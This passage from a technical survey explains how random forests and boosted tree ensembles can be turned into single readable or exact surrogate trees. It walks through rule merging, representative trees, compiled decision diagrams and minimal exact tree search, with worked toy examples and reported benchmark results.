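To handle noisy splits, the algorithm searches for the best split about 100 times at each node, drawing a fresh sample each time. It then selects the most frequent feature and the most frequent split value for that feature. This keeps small errors near the root from spreading to later splits. In a simulation with nine splits, the repeated searches chose the same feature every time at eight splits and 97% of the time at the ninth.

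Repetition is slow, so Lu and Lee use it only for the top splits, which people are meant to read, and attach large ordinary subtrees below. On the Boston housing data, with 506 observations, the combined tree had a mean squared error of 14.9, compared with 10.9 for the forest it imitated and 24.9 for an ordinary tree. The readable splits accounted for about three quarters of the variation that the combined tree explained, so their error alone would be higher than 14.9.

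Uniform sampling needs too many inputs when there are many features, so Lu and Lee recommend it for problems with fewer than about 20 continuous features. It also queries the model where no data exist. When Lu and Lee imitated a support vector machine (a different kind of classifier) trained on the same housing data, two of the readable splits had a branch that contained none of the 506 observations. Arzamasov and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments with uniform inputs.

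### Variation in the forest itself

All these tests hold the forest fixed. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, distinguish variation from sampling queries, which more queries reduce, from uncertainty in the original model, which only more training data can reduce. Their method extends the stability test from trees to rule lists and formulas, but it addresses only the variation from sampling queries.

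In the toy example, enough queries will always lead to a first split at x = 5. Suppose a forest trained on a new sample of data were identical except that its third tree split at x = 6.5 instead of 5. The best first split would then be x = 3, and a million queries would find it just as consistently. Each surrogate would be stable for its own forest, but the two would describe the same population differently.

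The 100 questionnaire trees all came from one forest, so the agreement among 92 of them shows that the queries had little influence on the first four layers. It doesn't show that another 836 patients would lead to the same four questions. Adding trees to the forest would average out its random resampling, but the forest would still depend on the patients in the training data. Measuring that dependence would require retraining the forest on different samples and extracting a tree from each. Bastani and colleagues came close when they trained their breast cancer and student forests on ten random splits of the data, but both the forest and the queries changed each time, so the differences between trees can't be attributed to one or the other.

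*Approximation Trees* uses the forest's uncertainty to decide when to stop splitting. For suitably built random forests, statisticians can estimate how much a prediction would vary across training samples. The algorithm tests whether the forest's predictions within a leaf differ by more than this variation would produce. If they don't, a further split would probably reflect chance variation in the training data. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, forests usually contained more real structure than a surrogate of ordinary depth could capture, so the trees tended to stop too early.

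The choice of model also affects the tree. In Lu and Lee's housing example, the three most important features in the surrogate for the forest were the share of lower-status residents, the number of rooms and air pollution. For the support vector machine, they were the share of lower-status residents, crime and the number of rooms. Lu and Lee consider both explanations valid and suggest choosing according to a client's interests, such as safety or the natural environment. That works if the client wants to know what a particular model does. Choosing is harder if the client wants to know what drives house prices, because the two models give different answers and neither surrogate can show which is closer to the truth.

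## Building one tree from a forest's own splits and rules

A method with access to a forest's structure can read the splits in its trees and build the surrogate from them, whereas a method that can only query the forest has to search for those boundaries. Some methods combine rules from different trees into one tree, while others look for a single tree that resembles the forest's trees as closely as possible. Because both approaches use the trees' structure, they work only on tree ensembles.

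### From paths to rules to one tree

In *Explainable Decision Forest*, Sagi and Rokach (2020) took the first approach and called the result a forest-based tree. Their method removes some of the forest's trees, merges the remaining trees' rules into one set and organises that set as a tree.

To thin out the forest, the method starts with the most accurate tree, tries adding each of the others and keeps the pair with the highest AUROC. It then adds the best third tree and continues until adding another no longer helps. Khalifa, Aly and Abdelkader (2023), in *Improved Version of Explainable Decision Forest*, kept at least ten trees from forests of 100.

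Each path through a remaining tree gives one rule, with the class probabilities of its leaf. The method merges two trees by pairing each rule of one with each rule of the other and dropping any pair whose rules contradict each other. It then merges the result with the next tree. In the three-tree forest from the first section, Tree 1 has one rule for each side of x = 3 and Tree 2 has one for each side of y = 3, which makes four pairs. Pairing these four with the two rules of Tree 3 makes eight, but the method drops two that require x to be both below 3 and at least 5. The remaining six rules describe the forest's six cells, and each includes the votes of all three trees.

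With larger trees, the number of rules soon becomes unmanageable. Ten trees with 32 leaves each have 32¹⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. The method therefore also discards rules that few inputs are likely to satisfy. Keeping every consistent rule would make the final tree exact but possibly enormous. Khalifa and colleagues kept at most 3,000 rules after each merge, so merging the next tree could produce at most 96,000.

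The last stage grows a tree much like an ordinary one, but splits a set of rules instead of training cases (Büttner, 2024, *Interpretable Classification of Imbalanced Medical Data with Greedy Decision Trees*). At each node, the algorithm picks the split that most reduces entropy, a measure of impurity equal to −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each class's share. Rules that satisfy the condition go to one branch, rules that violate it go to the other, and rules that don't mention the feature being tested go to both. The algorithm stops splitting a group when all its rules predict the same class or when a split would no longer make the groups smaller.

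Three of the six rules in the example predict A and three predict B, so the entropy is 1. A split at x = 3 puts two A rules on one side. The other side has one A rule and three B rules, with an entropy of 0.81, so the gain is 1 − (4/6 × 0.81) = 0.46. The split at x = 5 has the same gain, and the split at y = 3 gains only 0.08. After two more splits, the tree has four leaves and matches the forest exactly, without the thin strips of error that appear when CART places its splits between sampled points.

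If the method may keep only five rules, however, it must discard the rule for one of the two cells in the middle strip (x from 3 to below 5), because they have the smallest area. If it discards the rule for the fourth cell, a single split at x = 3 separates the other five, which again gives the one-split surrogate with a fidelity of 87.5%.

The gain also counts each rule equally, however many inputs it covers, so a rule that applies to one patient in a thousand influences the splits as much as a rule that applies to one in three. This, combined with copying rules into both branches, can produce a deep tree.

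### How well forest-based trees predict

Sagi and Rokach tested the method on 33 data sets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection, and found that the tree usually came close to the forest's AUROC. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, so similar scores don't establish the tree's fidelity to the forest. The thinning step also chooses trees for their AUROC rather than their agreement with the full forest, so the final tree describes the thinned forest, while a reader may want the full one explained.

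Khalifa and colleagues ran the method on 30 UCI data sets with a faster thinning step that selects the same trees. For a forest of 400 trees trained on car evaluations, this step took 21 seconds instead of 71 minutes. The single trees built from the forests had AUROCs between 0.77 and 1. Khalifa and colleagues compared them only with the single trees from the slower version, which had identical scores, so the results don't measure how much performance is lost by replacing the forest with one tree. On data about liver patients, the tree classified 69.9% of test cases correctly, slightly worse than always predicting the larger class, which contained about 72% of patients.

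Büttner compared all three kinds of model on three prediction tasks using hospital data. Two tasks were to predict whether intensive-care patients would die, one with the original proportions of deaths and survivors and the other with equal numbers of each. The third was to predict delirium after surgery. The table shows the average AUROC over 30 runs.

| Task | Forest | Forest-based tree | Ordinary tree | Average depth of forest-based tree |
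|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, original class shares | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 12.9 |
| Death, equal class shares | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 11.4 |
| Delirium | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 14.3 |

The forest-based tree did better than an ordinary tree only on the delirium data. Scores varied between runs (standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.06), so the smaller differences are uncertain. The difference in depth is much clearer. Büttner limited the ordinary trees to five levels, while a reader of the forest-based tree might have to remember more than a dozen conditions for one patient.

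Büttner reports that Sagi and Rokach expected their method to be most useful where a forest performs much better than a single tree. Büttner considers the results evidence against this expectation, but they fit it fairly well. The forest's lead was 0.09 on the delirium data and at most 0.02 on the other two tasks, where there was almost nothing to gain. But a small lead doesn't explain why the forest-based tree did worse than the ordinary one. The discarded rules may be part of the reason, since the intensive-care data contain many laboratory measurements, which allow many combinations of conditions.

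### Extending the method to boosted trees

The original method suited forests with a fairly small number of deep, independently trained trees, whereas boosted ensembles usually have many shallow trees that depend on one another. Sagi and Rokach (2021), in *Approximating XGBoost with an Interpretable Decision Tree*, adapted the method to XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting. The new version takes into account the share of each class in the training data and which rules apply to actual training cases. Users can also set a maximum depth. A limit of five levels, for example, guarantees at most 32 leaves.

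The resulting tree approximated XGBoost's performance only "in some cases", a weaker result than for random forests. One plausible reason is that it is harder to remove trees from a boosted model, since removing one brings back the error it corrected. Removing one tree from a random forest of 100 rarely changes the majority vote.

Concentrating on rules that apply to training cases keeps the rule set small, but it also leaves out what the ensemble does elsewhere.

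### Measuring how far apart two trees are

The second approach starts from the trees themselves. In 2012 Banerjee and colleagues proposed explaining a forest by its most representative tree, the one with the smallest average distance to all the others. One can measure the distance between two trees by comparing their predictions on the same inputs, by checking whether they put the same pairs of inputs together in a leaf, or by comparing the features they split on.

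The simplest comparison of features counts those that one tree uses and the other doesn't. It ignores where in the tree a feature appears and how often. A later version, which Kronziel and colleagues use in their study of small groups of trees, gives each feature v a usage score,

U(v) = (sum of 1/2^(level − 1) over all splits on v) / (number of levels with splits),

where the root is level 1. The distance between two trees is the sum over all features of (U₁(v) − U₂(v))².

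Suppose one tree splits on age at the root and on cholesterol in one branch below it. Age has a score of 1/2 and cholesterol 1/4. A tree that uses the two features in the opposite order has the scores swapped, so the distance between the trees is (1/4)² + (1/4)² = 1/8. With the simpler count, the distance would be zero.

Even the weighted distance doesn't depend on split values or predictions. In the three-tree forest, Trees 1 and 3 both split on x at the root, so the distance between them is zero, although one splits at 3 and the other at 5. A tree that predicted B below 3 and A above it would also be at distance zero from Tree 1, even though the two trees would give different predictions for every input.

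### Choosing a tree from the forest

Trees 1 and 3 are each at a distance of 2 from Tree 2, which splits on y. Each has an average distance of 1 to the other trees, compared with 2 for Tree 2, so they tie as the most representative. Both have a fidelity of 87.5%, but neither shows that y matters.

The advantage of this method is that every split in the surrogate comes from a tree that votes in the forest, but the surrogate also inherits that tree's flaws. If a random forest draws 10 of 100 features for each split and only four of the 100 affect the outcome, about 65% of draws will include none of those four. The tree may then split on noise, even at the root, where a reader would expect the most important feature. Other trees in the forest can outvote such a split, but nothing corrects it when the tree is shown alone.

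The trees in a forest are also often deep, and Mairhöfer and colleagues note that one can't make the chosen tree smaller without changing the selection method or the forest.

### Growing an artificial representative tree

To avoid these flaws, Laabs, Kronziel and colleagues (2024) grow a new tree from the forest's splits, using the following algorithm from *Construction of Artificial Most Representative Trees by Minimizing Tree-Based Distance Measures*.

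1. Collect the splits that occur in the forest. To save time, the user can restrict them to important features and to a few split values per feature.
2. Build every possible tree with one split and keep the one with the smallest average distance to the forest's trees.
3. Build every tree that adds one more split, and again keep the closest.
4. Repeat until another split no longer reduces the distance.

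Each leaf then predicts the average outcome, or the most common class, among the training cases that reach it. So if the distance compares only features, building the tree doesn't use the forest's predictions.

In the toy example, a tree with one split on x has an average distance of 0.67 to the forest's three trees, compared with 1.33 for a tree with one split on y. The algorithm starts with the split on x, say at x = 3. Adding a split at y = 3 on the side where x is at least 3 reduces the average distance to 0.48, and no further split reduces it. If the training cases are spread evenly over the rectangle and their outcomes match the forest's classes, both leaves below the y split predict B, so the new split doesn't change the predictions and fidelity remains 87.5%.

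A four-leaf tree can match this forest exactly. It splits first at y = 3, then at x = 3 on the lower side and at x = 5 on the upper side. But its average distance is 0.50, so the three-leaf tree scores better on the algorithm's criterion, even though it misclassifies an eighth of the rectangle. A distance based on predictions would avoid this problem, but it would ignore which features the trees use.

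In simulations by Laabs and colleagues, artificial trees reflected the forest's predictive performance better than most representative trees did and used far fewer noise features. Kronziel (2024) adds in *Artificial Representative Trees as Interpretable Surrogates for Random Forests* that they also tended to leave out more of the relevant features. In a preliminary comparison with trees trained on the forest's predictions, Kronziel found that the artificial trees predicted the outcome better and used fewer noise features, but the trained trees had higher fidelity. Since the trained trees needed only query access to the forest, access to its structure mainly helped with choosing relevant features.

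Artificial trees also appear to be more stable. In *Beyond Point Prediction*, Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) used them as prediction models in their own right on 21 benchmark data sets and a US health survey. When they repeated the procedure on different parts of the data, the artificial trees selected the same features much more consistently than ordinary trees, but the ordinary trees predicted slightly better. Each repetition trained a new forest, so the comparison includes variation between forests, which the query-based stability tests in the previous section leave out. Trees that select the same features can still differ in the order and values of their splits.

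Adding one split at a time can miss a better tree that needs two new splits at once. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) avoids this by using an optimisation solver to choose all the splits together. Its representative trees had an average fidelity of 94.1% at depths 2 and 3 and 92.4% at depth 4, where the optimisation problem is harder to solve. The trees are shallow, but each split can combine several features, which makes it harder to read than a split on one feature, such as "x is below 3".

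### Several small trees instead of one

A single representative tree may hide differences between the trees in a forest, so Kronziel and colleagues studied whether a few trees can capture patterns that one misses. They measured the weighted distance between every pair of trees in a 500-tree forest and used these distances to place the trees on a plane, with similar trees close together. They then clustered the trees into one to ten groups. From each group, they either picked the most representative tree or grew an artificial one, and they averaged the predictions of the resulting trees. For comparison, they took the same number of trees with the lowest average distance to the others in the whole forest, and the same number at random.

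The study simulated two settings, with 100 repetitions of each. In one, the outcome was the sum of four of the 100 features plus noise. In the other, eight of the 100 affected the outcome, through curved effects and interactions. The study also used 19 benchmark data sets with numerical outcomes. Growing the artificial trees took a median of about 12 minutes, compared with under a second for picking members of the forest. On five of the larger benchmark data sets, some runs exceeded the 15-hour limit, so the comparison with artificial trees covers only the other 14.

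Kronziel and colleagues measured fidelity by the mean squared difference between the forest's predictions and those of the small group. Fidelity generally improved as they added trees. In the simulations, artificial trees were closer to the forest than the same number of picked members, especially with only a few trees. On most benchmark data sets, however, the picked members were closer, particularly in larger groups. Randomly chosen trees did nearly as well as carefully picked ones once there were enough of them.

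Averaging more trees reduces error even when the trees differ only by chance, so an improvement with more trees doesn't show that the groups capture different patterns. The researchers therefore also divided the forest into random groups and grew one artificial tree for each. In the simulations, trees from similarity-based groups were generally closer to the forest than trees from random groups. The same was often true on the benchmarks, most clearly on Boston housing and three other data sets. Grouping by similarity improved accuracy less consistently.

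This is moderate evidence that forests contain distinct kinds of trees and that a single representative obscures the differences between them. But the random groups were about equal in size, while the similarity-based groups could vary, which may explain part of the advantage. The researchers also measured only whether predictions were stable, so the results don't show whether the same kinds of tree would reappear in a forest trained on new data.

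### Whether a handful of trees is still readable

The toy forest's trees form two groups according to the feature they use. Trees 1 and 3 split on x, and Tree 2 splits on y. If Trees 1 and 2 represent these groups, a reader can see that the forest uses both features, which the single most representative tree did not show. But the pair reproduces the forest's predictions poorly. Kronziel and colleagues give each representative equal weight, although two of the forest's three trees split on x. The vote is therefore tied wherever Trees 1 and 2 disagree, which is on half of the rectangle.

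A group of trees is also harder to use than a single tree of the same size. In the linear simulation, every leaf of the artificial trees held at least 100 of the 1,000 training cases, so each tree could have at most ten leaves. A person could still read five such trees, which have up to 50 leaves in total. But no single rule explains a prediction, because the reader has to follow a path through each of the five trees and average the results. Those paths can end in up to 100,000 different combinations of leaves.

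The study includes a score that combines test error with a penalty for every leaf. With 1,000 test cases, an extra leaf must reduce the squared error by about 2.7% to improve the score, and a second tree with ten leaves must reduce it by about 24%. The score generally got worse with more trees, so by this deliberately strict standard, the gain in accuracy did not justify giving people more trees to read.

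A short set of rules can still be a worthwhile replacement for the single tree. In the household income example from the first section, Liu and colleagues selected ten rules from the 32,000 in the boosted ensemble and gave each a weight. The ten rules explained 50% of the variance in income, compared with 55% for the ensemble and 28% for the four-leaf tree. A reader can calculate a prediction by adding the contributions of the rules that apply, as with a medical scorecard.

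Whether a few trees are a readable explanation therefore depends on what the reader wants to do with them. A researcher who wants to know which patterns recur in a forest can compare three small trees without averaging them. A doctor who has to justify one decision to a patient needs a rule that leads to it, and three trees may give three conflicting rules. Kronziel and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether such groups of trees help people understand a forest's predictions.

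## Joining a forest's trees into one exact tree

Forest-based trees lose fidelity because the method discards rules to keep their number manageable. In *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen (2025) build an exact tree by joining the forest's trees end to end without discarding anything. The resulting tree is large, and most of their work goes into reducing its size.

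### Attaching each tree to the leaves of the one before

The basic construction, described in the discussion of Domingos's work, attaches a copy of the next tree to every leaf and labels the final leaves by majority vote. Murtovi and colleagues' method keeps a running vote count along each path. An input goes through the same tests in the joined tree as in the separate trees, one tree after another, so it receives the same votes. The joined tree is therefore exact, as long as it breaks ties the same way as the forest.

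Adding a tree with m leaves multiplies the number of leaves in the joined tree by m, so joining n such trees gives mⁿ leaves. A tree of depth 4 can have 16 leaves, so joining 15 such trees can give 16¹⁵, or about 10¹⁸, leaves.

The three-tree forest from the first section has two leaves per tree, so its joined tree has 2³ = 8.

| x below 3? | y below 3? | x below 5? | Votes for A and B | Final leaf |
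|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 and 1 | A |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 and 2 | B |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 and 0 | A |
| Yes | No | No | 2 and 1 | A |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 and 2 | B |
| No | Yes | No | 0 and 3 | B |
| No | No | Yes | 2 and 1 | A |
| No | No | No | 1 and 2 | B |

No input can reach the second or fourth leaf, and the other six are the forest's six cells.

### From eight leaves to four

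Murtovi and colleagues avoid the impossible leaves by tracking the range of values each feature can still take on the current path. On a path where x is below 3, the test "x is below 5" is always true, so the method skips it and takes the "yes" branch. In the example, six leaves remain.

The method also stops a path as soon as one class has won. If x is at least 3 and y is below 3, the first two trees both vote for B, and the third tree cannot change the result. A single leaf then replaces two, which leaves five. On the side where x is below 3, the split on y now leads to A either way, so the method removes it. The finished tree has four leaves and a depth of 3:

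- If x is below 3, predict A.
- Otherwise, if y is below 3, predict B.
- Otherwise, predict A if x is below 5 and B if not.

In a large forest, stopping when a class has won comes late. With 100 trees and two classes, no class can be sure of winning before the 51st tree, and by then the joined tree may already be enormous. Murtovi and colleagues therefore look ahead. At each leaf, the method checks which leaves of the remaining trees the current path can still reach. If all the reachable leaves of a tree have the same class, that tree's vote is fixed. The path can end when

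leader's votes > runner-up's votes + number of undecided trees,

where both vote totals include the fixed votes. Suppose A leads B by 15 votes to 5 after 20 of 100 trees, and the look-ahead finds 40 fixed votes for A, 10 for B and 30 undecided trees. A then has 55 votes, B can reach at most 45, and the path ends after a fifth of the forest. In the toy forest, the look-ahead finds that Tree 3 must vote for A whenever x is below 3. A has two votes after the first tree, and the method never attaches Tree 2 on that side.

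Looking ahead takes time because the method has to search every remaining tree. When Murtovi and colleagues looked ahead at every leaf, joining was slower on average than with ordinary early stopping. It was faster when they looked ahead only in the first half of the forest, and only when the leading class had at least 70% of the votes so far.

The order in which the trees are joined also affects the result, and it can differ between paths. The fastest version in the paper always attaches the tree with the fewest leaves still reachable, to limit the number of branches. In the toy forest, starting with Tree 2 would be better because it can give the four-leaf tree from the previous section that splits first on y and has a depth of 2 instead of 3. Counting leaves doesn't single out Tree 2, since all three trees have two leaves.

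*Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles* (Murtovi, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, adds a step that simplifies each tree before attaching it. Suppose a path establishes that y is below 2. The next tree splits at x = 5 and predicts A on one side. On the other, it predicts A if y is below 3 and B otherwise. On this path the tree always votes for A, so its split on x is unnecessary. Copying the split anyway would mean attaching all the remaining trees twice, once on each side. Later tests on x would have different outcomes on the two sides, which could make the two copies too different to merge.

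### Shared subtrees and decision diagrams

The table above contains the test "x is below 5" four times. In two of those places the vote is tied at one each, so the test leads to A if yes and to B if no. Murtovi and colleagues store a repeated subtree like this once and point both branches to it. Their program keeps a record of every subtree it has built and reuses any that match.

Strictly speaking, the result is a graph, not a tree, because its branches can rejoin. A reader can still follow an input from the top to a leaf, but different routes may lead to the same subtree. The reported sizes count each shared subtree once, so they understate how large the tree would be with every copy written out.

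Gossen and Steffen (2021), in *Algebraic aggregation of random forests*, had already represented a forest exactly with a decision diagram, a more regular kind of graph. All paths in their diagram follow one fixed order of tests, such as "x is below 3", then "y is below 3", then "x is below 5", though a path can skip tests it doesn't need. The program merges identical parts and removes any test whose two branches lead to the same place. If we treat the tests as unrelated yes/no questions, each function has exactly one smallest diagram for a given order. The fixed order prevents a diagram from testing x first on one branch and y first on another, as a tree can, but it makes identical parts easier to find and merge.

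To build the diagram, Gossen and Steffen turn each tree into a small diagram whose leaves hold votes, such as (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. They add these diagrams together one by one and, at the end, replace each vote count with the winning class. Until then, the diagram must distinguish a vote of 60 to 40 from one of 61 to 39, although A wins both. For one forest in Murtovi's dissertation, the diagram with vote counts was 141 times as large as the final one. Joining avoids this intermediate stage because it follows one path at a time to its final class.

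Sharing can make a diagram far smaller than a tree. Take a forest of 21 trees, each with a single split on its own yes/no feature. A diagram needs one test for each pair of vote counts from 0 to 10, and it stops when either class reaches 11 votes. That takes 11 × 11 = 121 tests and two leaves. A tree needs a separate leaf for every sequence of votes that leads to a decision, which gives 705,432 leaves. Reordering the tests doesn't help, because the features all play the same role. No readable exact tree exists for this forest, even though its rule fits in one sentence: predict A if at least 11 of the 21 trees vote for A.

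### Results on nineteen forests

Murtovi and colleagues tested the method on 19 data sets, using forests of 15 to 100 trees with a depth of at most 4. Their fastest version was on average 13.6 times faster than Gossen and Steffen's diagram method, to which they had also added early stopping. For a forest trained on the ecoli data, the time fell from 55 minutes to 20 seconds. The joined graphs were on average about three times as large as the diagrams.

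The table gives sizes for six of the forests, counting both splits and leaves as nodes. The last column comes from the dissertation, where Murtovi simplified each tree before attaching it and used the same tree order on every path.

| Data set | Trees | Nodes in the forest | Diagram | Joined graph | Joined graph after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 100 | 1,364 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
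| iris | 100 | 1,200 | 1,802 | 1,765 | 1,734 |
| banknote | 100 | 1,998 | 57,066 | 84,462 | 46,417 |
| ecoli | 100 | 2,532 | 1,109,022 | 1,181,757 | 848,456 |
| ring | 25 | 625 | 190,706 | 106,994,692 | 340,078 |
| twonorm | 15 | 465 | 9,286,188 | 223,709,342 | 11,170,913 |

The number of trees is a poor predictor of the size of the result. The threeOf9 data have nine features, and the forest uses only one test for each, so there are at most 2⁹ = 512 cells however many trees vote. Its 100 trees were equivalent to a single split. The 15 trees for twonorm use 225 different tests, which can combine in far more ways. On the iris data, Gossen and Steffen's diagram had 1,458 nodes for a forest of 1,000 trees and 1,267 for one of 10,000, presumably because most of the additional trees repeated tests already in the forest.

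Joining was slower than the diagram method only on the ring data set, where it took 57 minutes instead of two and a half and produced a graph 561 times as large as the diagram. Using one tree order throughout made more subtrees match, which shrank the graph from 107 million nodes to 5.1 million. Simplifying each tree first reduced it further, to 340,078 nodes. With simplification, joining was about 20 times as fast on average as an improved version of the diagram method, and its graphs were slightly smaller than the diagrams.

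All these versions of the ring graph have a fidelity of 100%, but that doesn't make any of them readable. The largest has more than 300 times as many nodes as the smallest. A tree with 32 leaves, the most that Bastani and colleagues' users could easily reason about, has 63 nodes. Only three of the 19 forests gave graphs of roughly that size or smaller, and all three used just one test per feature. Gossen and Steffen say their diagrams are as easy to understand as ordinary decision trees. That is plausible for the 11-node diagram they obtained from 10,000 trees on the Lenses data, but much less plausible for most of the others. Even their introductory example, a forest of three trees, produced a diagram of 50 nodes. Murtovi acknowledges that the graphs for realistic models are often too large to inspect directly.

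A reader of the ring model would be better off with the original 25 trees, which have 625 nodes in total. The joined graph is so much larger partly because it has to cover every combination of feature values, including those that never occur. A path through it can contain at most 100 tests, four from each tree, so 107 million nodes require at least a million different paths. The 7,400 records in the data set can follow at most 7,400 of these paths. A surrogate fitted to realistic inputs can leave out the unused paths, but an exact tree has to include them. This helps an auditor worried about unusual cases but makes the tree much harder to read.

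### What a very large exact tree is good for

A computer can search a graph that no person could read, for example to check whether a rule holds for every possible input. To test whether the toy forest ever predicts A when x is at least 5, a program follows only the branches consistent with that condition. The first test sends it to the side where x is at least 3. From there, it reaches B whether y is below 3 or at least 3, so the forest never predicts A when x is at least 5. Testing the forest on a sample of inputs could not prove this, however large the sample. Murtovi, Bainczyk and colleagues (2023) built a tool called Forest GUMP that runs such checks and can also determine whether two forests make the same prediction for every input.

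The diagram also shortens individual predictions. For 10,000 trees on the iris data, Gossen and Steffen counted an average of about 44,000 steps per prediction for the forest, including counting the votes, and seven for the diagram. A person who wants to understand one prediction therefore has only a few tests to follow, even if the whole diagram is unreadable. A program can reduce the path further to a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. In Murtovi's experiments with random forests, this reduction took less than a millisecond on average for each of the 19 data sets.

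Another option is to ask about one class at a time. Replacing the chosen class with "yes" and all others with "no" removes the need for tests that only separate the other classes. In Gossen and Steffen's introductory example, this reduced the diagram from 50 nodes to 15 for one of the three iris species.

These uses are possible only if the graph can be built. The forests in the experiments were shallow, and deeper trees would multiply the number of paths. Boosted trees are even harder to join. The method can keep a running total of scores instead of votes, but the totals rarely coincide, so few subtrees can be shared. Murtovi could not process 11 of 21 boosted models in a reasonable time. For such models, it can be more practical to give each question to a general-purpose logic solver, which takes longer per question but doesn't need the complete graph.

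An exact representation can be much smaller if it doesn't have to consist of paths. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) write the conditions for each class as a circuit, a formula made of "and" and "or" steps. The toy forest predicts A if at least two of three conditions hold: x is below 3, y is at least 3, and x is below 5. A large forest has too many possible majorities to list, so Ji and Darwiche use a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that sorts the votes. For two yes/no votes, "or" gives the larger and "and" the smaller. After sorting, the middle position shows whether at least half the trees voted for the class. For a ring forest with the same number of trees and the same depth as Murtovi's, the circuits had 641 nodes in total, versus 190,706 for the diagram.

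The circuits are compact because they keep the trees separate and add only what is needed to count votes, but they have no path from root to leaf that a reader could follow. They are also less convenient for a computer to analyse, so Ji and Darwiche convert them back into graphs of splits to answer questions about individual decisions efficiently. For ring, these graphs had an average of about 206,000 nodes per class. Ji and Darwiche used the graphs to calculate the smallest number of features that would have to change to alter a decision, for up to 100 test cases from each of the 19 data sets. The average was below two in every data set.

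## Finding the smallest exact tree

The size of a joined tree depends on the order of joining and on how thoroughly the method simplifies along the way, so a huge tree may be due more to the method than to the forest. Vidal and colleagues removed this ambiguity by searching for the smallest exact tree. Their search uses only the forest's split values and final predictions, not how its trees are arranged. It can minimise the exact tree's depth, its number of leaves, or the depth first and then the number of leaves among the shallowest trees.

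### Cells and regions

The method first collects every split value in the forest. If a feature has k different split values, they divide it into k + 1 intervals, and a cell is a combination of one interval from each feature. With p features, the number of cells is

(k₁ + 1) × (k₂ + 1) × … × (k_p + 1).

The three-tree forest from the first section has two split values on x (3 and 5) and one on y (3), which gives 3 × 2 = 6 cells. Because the forest's prediction is constant within a cell, an exact tree never needs a split value that the forest doesn't use. A split at x = 4, for example, would cut through two cells, and within each cell the prediction is the same on both sides of the split.

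A region is a box made of neighbouring cells, such as all cells where x is below 5. Every node of a tree covers one region, and a split divides that region into two smaller ones. Along each feature, a region covers a range of consecutive intervals, set by its first and last interval. A feature with k split values has (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 possible ranges, and the number of regions is the product of these counts across the features. The toy forest has 6 possible ranges of x and 3 of y, so it has 18 regions.

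Both numbers grow quickly. A feature with nine split values has 10 intervals and 55 ranges, so five such features produce 100,000 cells and about 503 million regions.

### From small regions to the whole space

Vidal and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones, storing their answers and reusing them. Let D(R) be the depth of the shallowest exact tree for a region R. If the forest makes the same prediction everywhere in R, a single leaf is enough and D(R) = 0. Otherwise,

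D(R) = the minimum, over all possible splits of R, of 1 + max(D(left side), D(right side)).

The 1 counts the split, and the formula takes the maximum because the deeper side determines the tree's depth. The table gives D for all 18 regions of the toy forest.

| Range of x | y below 3 | y at least 3 | All y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to below 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At least 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
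| Below 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| At least 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All x | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right entry gives the minimum depth for the whole plane. A first split at x = 3 leaves one side with depth 0 and the other with depth 2, so the tree has depth 3. A first split at x = 5 also gives depth 3. A first split at y = 3 leaves two sides of depth 1, so the tree has depth 2. The shallowest exact tree is therefore the four-leaf tree described earlier, with the y split at the root and the splits at x = 3 and x = 5 below it.

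Every exact tree has at least four leaves, because the cells of each class form an L shape, which takes at least two boxes to cover. Exact trees that start with x can also have four leaves, but they are one level deeper. CART would not find the shallower tree, because either split on x has a much larger gain at the root. The dynamic programme finds the shallower tree because it evaluates each split by the complete subtrees that follow.

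To minimise the number of leaves instead, the search assigns one leaf to a region with a single prediction. For any other region, it looks for the split whose two sides need the fewest leaves in total.

### Avoiding most of the regions

Solving every region would take too long for a realistic forest, so the search uses several shortcuts. One is that an exact tree for a region is also exact for any smaller region inside it, so a region needs at least as much depth as any part of it. If the search tries a split and the deeper side needs depth m, the whole region needs either m or m + 1. In the toy forest, trying x = 3 shows that the minimum depth is 2 or 3. The search can stop when it finds that the split on y achieves 2.

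Another shortcut compares split values on the same feature. Raising the split value enlarges the left side and shrinks the right side. If the left side already needs at least as much depth as the right, higher values cannot help, so the search can skip them. By starting in the middle and discarding half of the values each time, the search has to try at most four of nine split values. This works only for depth, because the number of leaves depends on the sum of both sides. A search for the fewest leaves may have to try all nine.

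The search also discards a split value from the start if the forest makes the same prediction on both sides of it everywhere.

### Why some forests defeat any known method

Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, whether one minimises depth, the number of leaves, or one and then the other. They did this by converting 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a forest. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, such as "a or b or not c". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

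For a formula with three clauses, the forest has five trees. Three of them each represent one clause, testing its three variables, and have eight leaves, seven that vote "true" and one that votes "false". The other two trees always vote "false". The forest predicts "true" only if at least three trees vote "true", so all three clauses must be satisfied. With k clauses, adding k − 1 trees that always vote "false" has the same effect.

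If no assignment satisfies the formula, the forest predicts "false" for every input, and the smallest exact tree is a single leaf. Otherwise, the tree must contain a leaf that predicts "true". A fast method for finding the smallest exact tree would therefore solve 3-SAT, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

The same forest shows that checking exactness is hard. Deciding whether the one-leaf tree "false" matches the forest everywhere means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. Comparing two single trees is much easier, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. A program can go through the pairs of leaves, one from each tree, and look for a pair that overlaps but predicts different classes. There is no comparably quick way to confirm, for every forest, that a given small tree matches it exactly.

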